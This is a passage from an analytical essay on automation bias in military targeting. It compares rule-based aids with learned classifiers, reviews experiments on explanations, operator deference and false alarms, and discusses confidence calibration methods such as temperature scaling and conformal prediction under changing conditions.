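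In a hypothetical case, two crews guard the same stretch of coast with identical radars and screens. Crew A's software adds up points by written rules, as Patriot's does. Crew B's is a classifier trained on recorded tracks. Both systems have been right equally often over the past year. Now both screens show a red "hostile" symbol for the same aircraft, and each crew has one minute to decide. The aircraft is a friendly transport with a broken IFF transponder that has left its safe-passage corridor to avoid a storm. The rules subtracted 40 points for leaving the corridor and 30 for the missing reply, taking the total below the cut-off of −60. The classifier produced the same label because nearly all the tracks in its training data that left a corridor without replying were hostile, but nobody knows that this is the reason.

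If their screens show only the symbol, the two crews are in the same position. Both can radio the aircraft, ask a neighbouring unit or look at the weather. Crew A gains nothing from a written rule that it can't see and has never studied. The source of the label can affect a crew's trust only through something the crew perceives or remembers, such as what instructors said about the system, its past errors or any reasons shown on the screen.

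If crew A has learned in training that an aircraft loses 40 points for leaving a corridor, someone may connect the label with the storm. Crew B could receive an equivalent warning only if testers had discovered that the classifier mislabels friendly aircraft that leave their routes. Written rules therefore make it easier to prepare a crew, although the Army did not use that advantage with the Patriot crews of 2003.

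The display could also affect the two crews differently. Suppose crew A's screen lists the two deductions, which are the exact reasons for the label. The crew can then consider an innocent explanation for each, the storm for one and a faulty transponder for the other. Crew B's screen could show a similar list, but a separate method would have to estimate it from the classifier's behaviour. If the estimate correctly lists the corridor and the missing reply, crew B gets almost the same help. If it wrongly lists the aircraft's speed, the crew may check the speed, find that it does look hostile, and become more confident in the wrong label.

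The difference is greatest after an accident. Crew A's engineers can find the 40-point deduction and reduce it. Crew B's engineers can replay the recorded track, changing one input at a time. They would find that the label changes when they add an IFF reply or move the aircraft back into its corridor, so the classifier isn't completely opaque to them. But they would have to fix it by training it on new examples, and they couldn't be sure it wouldn't make the same mistake on some combination of inputs they hadn't tried.

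### The case for leaving explanations to engineers

Wood accepts that explanations help engineers to design systems and find faults, but doubts that they help people in combat much. Many autonomous weapons in service, such as anti-radiation missiles, contain no AI, and a soldier who knows when they work and when they don't can use them responsibly without knowing why. If a weapon operates with no human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation. One written beforehand would either list too many possible factors to be useful or leave out the one that turned out to matter.

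When a person does supervise the system, the explanation may mislead. Wood takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program produces heatmaps of a dog photograph, marking the parts of the image that counted towards each label. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". The heatmaps show which parts of the image the program used, but not why those parts supported the label. A fuller explanation might expose the problem, but nobody in combat would have time to read it, and following it might take a computer scientist's training. Endsley largely agrees on both points, noting that methods for explaining AI have often been more useful to developers than to users, and that people who make decisions in real time can easily be overloaded.

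Wood also worries that commanders might assume anyone with general training could move from one explainable system to another, or might treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system acceptable to deploy. Wood would prefer operators to be more like the handlers of combat dogs. A handler can't read the dog's mind, but after long training together can predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist could. Wood's own dog has six kinds of sniffing that Wood can tell apart but could not teach a stranger to recognise from a description.

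The analogy with a dog handler depends on feedback. A handler soon finds out whether the dog was right. An image analyst often doesn't find out whether the classifier was right, and a developer can replace it overnight with a retrained version that behaves differently. Endsley cites research on mental models that are inaccurate and hard to change, which also gives reason to doubt that familiarity alone will produce good judgment.

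Wood is more persuasive about the Vincennes, where he thinks better communication would have helped more than an explanation of how Aegis worked. The crew lacked a plain indication that the airliner was climbing, which is a fact about the aircraft, not the computer's reasoning. The officer in the F-18 shootdown did need to know something about the machine, specifically what a launcher in its current mode would do once it became ready. Endsley recommends that displays give both kinds of information, including what the system detects, what mode it is in and what it is about to do. She cites two meta-analyses that found such displays improved people's understanding of the situation and raised their trust. Both rule-based systems and classifiers could have these displays without explaining how they chose a label.

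### What happens when people see explanations

Experiments on explanations test whether seeing a system's reasons helps people reject its wrong advice. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, and most of the explanation experiments they describe found no such benefit, or found the opposite. In one, 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI advice. Heatmaps improved their accuracy when the advice was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest, though the overall differences between the groups were not significant.

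Both short and long explanations caused problems. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the explanations with the least information were the most misleading when the advice was wrong. In a personnel-selection task with 1,403 people, complex explanations increased mental effort and made the advice harder to evaluate. In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions with 41 participants, none of the types of explanation tested significantly improved their ability to detect bad recommendations. Wood describes a similar dilemma, although none of these participants were in combat.

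Romeo and Conti's choice of studies may make explanations look worse than they are. They searched for studies of automation bias and overreliance, and excluded trust calibration work that didn't address automation bias. They also excluded conference papers, where much of the research on explainable AI appears.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, suggests why explanations might backfire. It asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000, and let them change their answers after seeing an AI's suggestion. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input so that its suggestions were right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the suggestion. On average, people gave up one correct answer for a wrong suggestion and corrected 0.6 wrong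 answers by following a right one.

People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a correct answer, other things being equal. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these beliefs went with accepting more wrong advice. The statistical model separates the routes as follows, with positive numbers meaning more wrong advice accepted:

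| Route from perceived transparency | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through belief in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

These estimates are less reliable than they look because the researchers measured the beliefs only after the twelve tasks, and people who had often followed the AI may then have described it more favourably. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and seeing one raised perceived transparency by just 0.19. Multiplying this by the total of 0.173 gives an effect of explanations of about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and giving up correct answers was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. Matschak and colleagues therefore provide a plausible mechanism but little evidence that explanations did much harm in this task.

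Explanations can also improve results without helping people spot errors. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

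If both differences were real and carried over to a targeting crew, the effect of explanations would depend on how often the classifier was right. At 90% accuracy, explanations would raise the share of correct decisions by about four percentage points. At 25%, the accuracy reported in the Air Force's 2021 test on unfamiliar sensor data, they would lower it by about half a point. They would help above roughly 33% accuracy and hurt below it. A trial in familiar conditions could therefore suggest that explanations protect against errors when they had only made people agree more with a program that was usually right.

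People may also like explanations without using them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that participants welcomed the explanations, and eye-tracking confirmed that they spent more time looking at them. The explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions participants accepted, and barely changed their confidence. The researchers concluded that the explanations reassured people without prompting them to evaluate the advice.

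Familiarity with AI did not reliably protect people from following wrong suggestions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with no AI experience were most likely to switch to a wrong suggestion when it came with a text explanation (73.3%), while those with experience were most likely to do so when it came with a bar chart (59.0%). Experienced participants were also slightly less likely to accept a correct suggestion when their own first choice was wrong (47.1%, against 51.0% for those without experience).

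### When explanations help

Explanations seem to work best when they make an answer easier to check. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Following a marked route through a maze takes much less effort than finding one, so checking the answer becomes worthwhile.

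Other helpful designs also give people something to compare with the advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that people question an AI more when its visual and written explanations conflict. For an analyst looking at a drone image, the equivalent might be a reference photograph of the vehicle type the classifier named. The photograph would help the analyst check the label, even though it wouldn't reveal the classifier's reasons.

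Heatmaps could expose some errors, such as a "tank" label based on the mud around the vehicle. They would help less with most of the failures Shaya measured on radar images, because recognition still collapsed in new places even with the background removed. In those cases the heatmap would highlight the vehicle, as an analyst would expect.

People can also check advice more carefully without seeing the reasons for it. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, 199 people received AI advice on substituting ingredients in food. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than those who got simple explanations, though they trusted and liked the system less. A crew with a minute to decide might not have time for an extra step like these.

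### Before and after the crew sees the label

Opacity probably adds little to overtrust at the console. A crew that sees only a red symbol can't read the reasons for it, whether rules or a classifier produced it, and explaining a classifier's labels may lead people to accept more of them without noticing more errors. But rules have an advantage when the screen lists the exact conditions that produced a label and the crew has time to check them. An experiment comparing such a display with an estimated explanation of a classifier would test the third premise more directly than existing studies, which mostly vary whether people see an explanation or what form it takes.

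Opacity makes it harder for other people to tell operators, before a system enters service, when to be careful. A reviewer can read a rule that treats every silent aircraft as suspicious and ask what will happen to one with a broken transponder. With a classifier, somebody has to think of that case unprompted and test it. Opacity also makes lawyers' work harder. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's report in 2020, noted that it was unclear how much predictability and understandability existing law required, or how anyone would measure them. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) still lists as an open question whether an AI process can count as discriminating, meaning able to distinguish military targets from civilians, if nobody can explain its outcome.

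Military policy has focused more on operators than on what happens after an accident. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, finds that armed forces tend to favour measures that give operators a general understanding of a system, without fully addressing accountability. But opacity hinders engineers and investigators more than it hinders a hurried crew. If they can't find the cause of a wrong label, they can't say which other labels to distrust, and their warning to operators will be either too vague to use or too narrow. Meanwhile the classifier may stay in service and be right often enough to regain its operators' trust.

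## What experiments with targeting aids have found

To test the claim that learned classifiers produce stronger overtrust than rules did, researchers can give people targets to identify and an aid that is sometimes wrong. Several teams have run such experiments since 2021, some with cadets or military aircrew. Most of the experiments compared an AI with a human adviser or varied how one AI behaved, so the results provide limited evidence about rules.

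### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran their experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The answer depended on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, the cadets judged ten more under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds, with some features partly or completely hidden.

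After most answers, an adviser offered its own identification, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. They randomly varied these descriptions and whether the advice was right. For comparison, they used 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken an identical experiment in 2022.

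The main results come from the five easier pictures, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change answer when advice was correct | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials only (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

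The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Both roughly double if only the trials with wrong advice are counted. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. These errors fit the strict definition of automation bias fairly well, because the picture contradicted the advice.

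Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret the figures of about 45% as algorithm aversion, but the trial counts cast doubt on this. They write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that is randomly right or wrong, about half of the trials with AI advice should qualify. Yet the number in the table is almost exactly the total number of easy trials with AI advice, which is about 519 (236 cadets judging five easy pictures each, with advice on 44% of them). The count therefore seems to include cadets who answered correctly, received AI advice that agreed, and had no reason to change their answer. If so, much of the 45% reflects agreement with the AI and is weak evidence of whether either group was averse to algorithms.

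The same problem probably makes the gap in automation bias between cadets and civilians look smaller than it was. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. If they did about as well on the easy pictures, wrong advice contradicted 77% of the cadets' first answers but only 52% of the civilians'. Of the people it contradicted, about 11% of cadets and 35% of civilians would then have switched to the wrong answer. These estimates are rough because the later pictures were harder than the practice ones.

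The civilians' low scores also make their behaviour look more reasonable. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, and has a good reason to follow one that has supposedly passed extensive tests. In the statistical model, practice scores did not predict errors, which counts against this explanation, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was not. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% and 6.1%). Neither description had a significant effect on the civilians. The ratio between the cadets' rates is safer to use than the rates themselves, because the paper's summary statistics put their overall rate of changing answers at 14%, higher than any of these figures.

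Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to trust an adviser more when it is described as well tested, but this one was wrong as often as the other. The cadets' trust followed what the researchers had told them, and the experiment does not show whether it would have followed the adviser's performance. Such officers might rely more on a poorly tested classifier if their army described it as well tested.

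The two groups also differed in ways that make it hard to attribute the result to military education. The samples were taken three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The cadets were 72% male and the civilians 43%, and the cadets scored about twice as high on a short AI quiz. The cadets were also more sceptical to begin with, and on balance disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while the civilians agreed by about 27. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. They received very little course credit for it, and wrong answers had no real consequences.

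The experiment measured only commission errors. Participants had to give a first answer before seeing any advice, so nobody could miss an aircraft because the aid failed to flag it. This order may also have reduced commission errors, as delaying the advice seems to have done in the food-substitution experiment that Romeo and Conti describe. A crew whose screen shows "hostile" as soon as a track appears has no first answer of its own to weigh against that label.

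### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

The 702 civilians came from a larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more balanced. To test this, they combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI and experience of using it into a single index.

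The results roughly followed the expected curve. In the statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. For familiarity alone, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, the chance rose from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%.

The top end of the curve is less certain than the middle. Only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and the average index score was 0.23 on a scale that runs to 1. The model's squared term produces a smooth bend even where there is little data. The raw averages also rise and then fall, but they level off among people with more AI background. The 16% figure for experts is therefore based on much less data than the difference between beginners and people with a little knowledge.

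A bigger difficulty is that the curve counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experts resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that they resisted bad advice. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that went from wrong to right, rather than right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The more knowledgeable people in this group seem to have been better at judging when to change their answers.

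Confidence in their own ability also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. Whether the algorithm was described as well tested made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, but those with more trust followed it more often when it was.

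The curve is based on different people measured at one moment, not the same people measured as they learn. It therefore does not establish that a short course on AI makes soldiers more prone to automation bias, though it is a reason to check. It also concerns general knowledge of AI, and an operator could understand how classifiers learn without knowing that the one on the console confuses two types of truck.

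### With and without evidence to check

People deferred to the machine far more often in the drone-strike experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which involved 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of possible destinations for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

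The robot randomly disagreed with participants half the time. When it did, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their first answers had been right 72.1% and 65.0% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3% after the robot disagreed. Participants also followed the robot on whether to fire in more than 60% of disagreements in both experiments.

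The robot's humanlike appearance explains very little of this. In the first experiment, a life-size humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than the same figure projected on a screen. The second experiment included a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, the version most like a targeting console. Participants reversed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with that machine and in 67.9% of disagreements with the talking humanoid.

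This was overtrust by definition, since the advice was worthless. But the participants had little chance to discover that, because nobody told them which answers were right. On a five-point scale, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 and their own 2.85, and anyone who believes the robot is better should usually defer to it. Their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about 32% of rounds, or roughly four out of 12. These participants experienced about six disagreements, and few people would notice the difference.

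Participants deferred to the aid mainly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 when they later reversed their answer and 66 when they kept it. They were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". In combat, this reluctance might protect somewhat against false "hostile" labels, although a crew that feared for its safety might have the opposite tendency.

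Holbrook and colleagues state that they did not design the task to resemble real military procedure. The most important difference is that participants could no longer see the evidence when the advice arrived, and had only an uncertain memory to compare with it. The experiment is therefore a poor test of automation bias in the strict sense. It is more relevant to an operator who sees a red symbol on a map and has no image to check it against.

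Participants in an Australian experiment had much better evidence, and the result was very different. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. Cadets could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and captions that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and in some of these the captions were wrong.

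The captions made no significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly, even though cadets often chose to shoot by mistake and correct captions could have prevented this. Read as a standard logit model, the estimates for the sharper version of one scene imply that cadets made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the object was a camera. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

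Dobos and colleagues think some cadets may have ignored the labels altogether because the researchers had told them the labels might be wrong. Their other explanation is that people prefer what they can see for themselves to second-hand information. The result challenges the assumption that soldiers will always give a machine's label some weight. An army that worried only about overtrust might buy a good classifier that its soldiers ignore.

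The amount of evidence that participants could check may explain much of the difference between these experiments. Deference was highest when participants had only their memory to check against, lower when they had a few seconds to study a picture, and undetectable when they had continuous video. The experiments also differed in their participants, their warnings and how they counted errors, so this pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, an operator's display could affect automation bias more than whether rules or a classifier produced the label.

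### Human advisers and AI advisers

The aircraft experiments give little support for the idea that people overtrust AI in particular, which should lead them to follow an AI more readily than an equally good human. The West Point cadets treated AI and human advice alike. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger sample, people followed a well-tested human analyst more than a well-tested algorithm, but followed an algorithm more than a human when both were still in testing. The researchers suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a person who is still learning.

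In a French experiment, military aircrew preferred target images from a human to those from a drone with AI. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, simulated an attack on ground targets close to friendly troops. A human controller on the ground and an autonomous drone with AI each supplied an aerial image of the supposed target, and the two images showed different places. The participant had five seconds to choose one. A percentage beside each source gave its reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The researchers paired equally plausible images, so the images themselves gave no reason to prefer either source.

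The participants were 37 student pilots aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational pilots and navigators aged 29 to 46 who had flown real missions of this kind. Each made 64 choices.

| Stated reliability | Students chose the human | Operational aircrew chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both groups mostly chose the source with the higher stated reliability. When the two sources were rated equally reliable, the operational aircrew clearly favoured the human. The students leaned the same way, but their preference could have arisen by chance, as could the difference between the two groups. The researchers had predicted that the aircrew, who were older and more experienced, would favour the AI. They may not have done so because they had worked with real ground controllers, whereas the AI drone was imaginary.

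Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent. They define it more broadly than usual, to include preferring an automated source over a human one. The images contained nothing to check, so no participant could neglect contrary evidence. Crews who prefer a human controller may still accept nearly every label from a machine when it is their only source.

Working with a machine for weeks or months might change how people respond to it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises for three months. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many civilians and how many soldiers to sacrifice, and the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths. About half of each group changed their answer, 20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human. When the assistant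 then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

Even after long acquaintance, the robot was therefore not noticeably more persuasive than the person. The study had no group that received no advice, so it is unclear how many cadets would have changed their answer just because someone asked them again. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so Tossell and colleagues measured influence rather than overtrust.

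Experiments that compare an AI with a person don't show how an AI compares with a rule-based system. People expect other people to make mistakes, can question them and can hold them responsible, but none of this applies to rule-based software such as Patriot's. Operators who trusted a classifier and a human analyst equally might still trust both more, or less, than a rule-based system.

### False alarms in a search for mines

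Lowering an aid's detection threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied this trade-off with 70 adults who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. A recognition aid, which the researchers said used computer vision, drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images at both settings. At one setting, it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it gave false alarms on 24% of the images without mines and missed 10% of the mines.

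Doubling the aid's false-alarm rate did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted it. However, participants who had not been told the rate became more willing to report a mine when the rate was higher. Those who had been told behaved about the same at both rates and trusted the aid more overall. A trust questionnaire can therefore miss a change in how people use an aid.

The aid did not improve results. Once participants had some practice, they were right on 84% of images without it and on 81% or 82% with it. They were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects with the high false-alarm setting than without the aid. Knocton and colleagues used students with no sonar experience, and trained operators might make better use of the rectangles.

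The experiment probably also understates how annoying false alarms would be at sea, because half of its images contained a mine. In the experiment, 87% of the aid's rectangles were correct at the low setting and 79% at the high one. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, those figures would fall to about 6% and 4%. Operators who have to check twenty rectangles to find one mine could easily stop looking at them. Written rules with the same error rates as a learned classifier would cause the same problem.

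### The names people give to these systems

Armies and manufacturers choose what to call their products, so the word "AI" could affect trust even if the software stayed the same. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) compared how people in a civilian management setting rated decision-making systems with different names. In one task, people trusted an "algorithm" about 0.56 points more than "artificial intelligence". An "automated system" and a "computer program" also scored slightly higher, but those differences were not significant.

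The ranking changed when the decision was about assigning work, and "algorithm" lost its advantage. People trusted artificial intelligence, an algorithm and an automated system significantly less than a human manager, but they trusted a computer program and the manager almost equally.

These ratings are mild evidence against the idea that people trust a system more when it is called AI. They are weak evidence about targeting because they measure attitudes to management decisions, not whether anyone followed wrong advice. The names also don't reliably distinguish rule-based systems from learned ones. A learned classifier is also an algorithm and a computer program, and many people who hear "automated system" may have no particular idea of how it works.

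### The missing comparison

No published military experiment appears to compare a rule-based aid with a learned one, or to describe the same aid as rule-based to some participants and as learned to others. Marchand and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for future work, between basic automation and an AI-based aid. They also doubt that results from the automated aids of earlier decades apply directly to present ones.

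Comparing old experiments with new ones cannot show whether people trust AI less than an automated checklist, because the conditions and measures differ. In the 1992 engine-fire experiment, about 75% of the pilots followed the faulty checklist with instruments in front of them. Holbrook's participants had only their memories to rely on, and they changed 58% to 67% of their answers when the robot disagreed. That range is a share of decisions rather than of people.

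*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), a civilian study, comes closer by comparing decision aids that made human-like mistakes with aids that made anti-human-like ones. The tasks were based on speed dates, criminal defendants and people's ages. Participants read the same introduction for both kinds of aid, apart from the task and the stated accuracy, which separates the effect of strange errors from the effect of being told that a machine is strange. But anti-human-like errors are not necessarily those of a learned classifier, and written rules can produce them too.

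A direct test could adapt the aircraft task. Engineers would build two equally accurate aids, one that applies written rules about wings and tails and another that has learned from labelled pictures. Researchers would tell half the users of each aid that people wrote its rules, and the other half that it learned from examples. If users of both aids followed more wrong advice when they believed the aid had learned from examples, the cause would be the reputation of learned systems. If they followed more wrong advice from one aid than the other, whatever they believed about it, the cause would be the aid's pattern of errors. A further version could show users the reasons for each label, which would be exact for the rules and estimated for the classifier.

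Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If people followed wrong advice 10% of the time with one aid and 15% with the other, a standard calculation shows that each group would need about 680 wrong-advice trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 236 West Point cadets produced only about 260 such trials on the easier pictures. The true requirement would be higher, because several answers from the same person carry less information than the same number from different people.

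## Can confidence scores restore calibrated trust?

Defenders of learned classifiers can accept that their failures are odd and their reasoning is unreadable, but still argue that operators need not overtrust them. A classifier computes a score along with each label, so the screen can show "tank, 95%" for one vehicle and "tank, 60%" for the next. A rule with a fixed cut-off puts the same red symbol on a borderline track and a clear one. If the scores are accurate, operators can use them to decide which labels to check, without having to understand the classifier or predict where it will fail.

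In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles. It scores 900 of the labels at 99% and gets nine of them wrong, and it scores the other 100 at 70% and gets 30 wrong. An analyst has time to check 100 labels and catches 80% of the errors among them. If the analyst picks the 100 at random, about 36 of the 39 errors get through. If the analyst checks the 100 with low scores, 15 get through. Fewer errors get through because the checks go where most of the errors are, even though neither the classifier nor the analyst has improved.

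### Measuring and correcting the scores

Developers usually measure how far scores depart from accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sort a classifier's outputs into groups with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of outputs in the group × gap between average score and accuracy)

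For example, 100 labels might fall into two groups:

| Labels in group | Average score | Correct labels | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 48 (80%) | 15 points | 0.6 × 15 = 9 |
| 40 | 70% | 26 (65%) | 5 points | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

The expected calibration error is 11 percentage points.

A calibration error of zero doesn't guarantee useful scores. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a system can achieve it by giving every output the same score. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every label is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst can't use the scores to decide which labels to check. Badly calibrated scores can still be informative. *Learning to Trust* (2026), an experiment on whether people learn to correct for an AI's misleading scores, used scores from which an ideal observer could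 have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time.

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which process an image through many layers of learned weights. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error of 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for an old five-layer network. This may be because training rewards high scores for the correct class. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still push the scores towards 100%, without a matching rise in accuracy on new images.

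Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number, called the temperature. A network computes a raw number for each class before it produces its scores. Developers divide all the raw numbers by the temperature, which they choose using labelled examples kept out of training. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together. At a temperature of 2, scores of 0.83 for tank, 0.12 for truck and 0.05 for bus become 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. "Tank" still comes first, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3.

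Temperature scaling can nevertheless change what the operator sees. If the screen shows a label only when its score passes 0.80, the vehicle in this example changes from "tank" to undecided, and somebody has to judge whether 0.80 is still the right threshold. Developers also have to measure each classifier now in service rather than rely on the 2017 figures, because some newer designs are much less overconfident before any correction.

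The same arithmetic would work for written rules. Patriot's software adds up points before it chooses a label, and engineers could calculate what share of recorded tracks with totals between −60 and −80 were hostile. If 30 out of 40 were, the screen could show 75% beside the symbol. Guo and colleagues describe this method, called histogram binning, as one of several alternatives to temperature scaling. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* proposes another way to combine evidence about a target, which would show the user both uncertainty and ignorance. So the reply supports displaying scores, but it gives learned classifiers less of an advantage than it first seems to.

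### Lists of possible labels

A classifier can also report a prediction set, a short list of labels with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose developers want lists that include the true label at least 90% of the time, and have 99 labelled images they kept out of training. They note the score the classifier gave to the correct class for each image, and rank these 99 scores from highest to lowest. If the 90th score is 0.10, the screen will list every class that scores at least 0.10 for a new image. The vehicle with scores of 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05 appears as "tank or truck", while a clearer image with 0.97 for tank appears as "tank" alone.

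The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, because it depends only on how a new image ranks among the 99 old ones. An analyst who sees "tank or truck" also knows what to look for, which a score of 83% doesn't show.

But the guarantee is an average over all images. If one object in a thousand is a missile, a system could leave "missile" off every list that should include it and still meet the 90% guarantee. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each class, but they need enough examples of missiles to do so, and real attacks supply few.

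### When conditions change

Temperature scaling and prediction sets both need labelled examples that resemble the data the classifier will process in use. Guo and colleagues state this assumption, and Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when it fails. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity, and compared several methods of producing scores. Accuracy fell as the distortion grew, but the scores did not fall enough to match. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low for mild distortions, but the error rose significantly for strong ones. When the researchers showed pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods produced confident labels, although none of the available labels could be right.

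Temperature scaling fails under distribution shift because the temperature stays the same. The right temperature might be 2 for summer photographs and 4 for snowy ones. To find the new value, developers need labelled pictures of vehicles in snow, but in the first weeks of a war they may have none.

On the larger image collections, training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their scores worked best under strong distortion. When the networks disagree about an unfamiliar image, the average score drops. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although calibration still got worse as the distortion grew. In the test on digits, one method had the lowest accuracy on familiar images, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have rejected it, but it was confidently wrong much less often on shifted or rotated images.

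In Shaya's radar tests, one network lost 74 points of accuracy in new scenes. To remain calibrated, it would have had to lower its average confidence score by as much. The 2021 Air Force program was overconfident by about 65 points.

In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, suppose that new conditions make 20% of the labels scored at 99% wrong, along with half of those scored at 70%. There are now 230 errors. An analyst who checks the 100 low-scoring labels catches 40 errors and misses 190, of which 180 are in labels scored at 99%. Checking 100 labels at random would miss about 212, so the scores still help the analyst choose which labels to check. But they don't show that most of the errors are now among the labels nobody checks, which could be disastrous for a unit that had cut its other checks because it relied on the scores.

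### When enemies are rare

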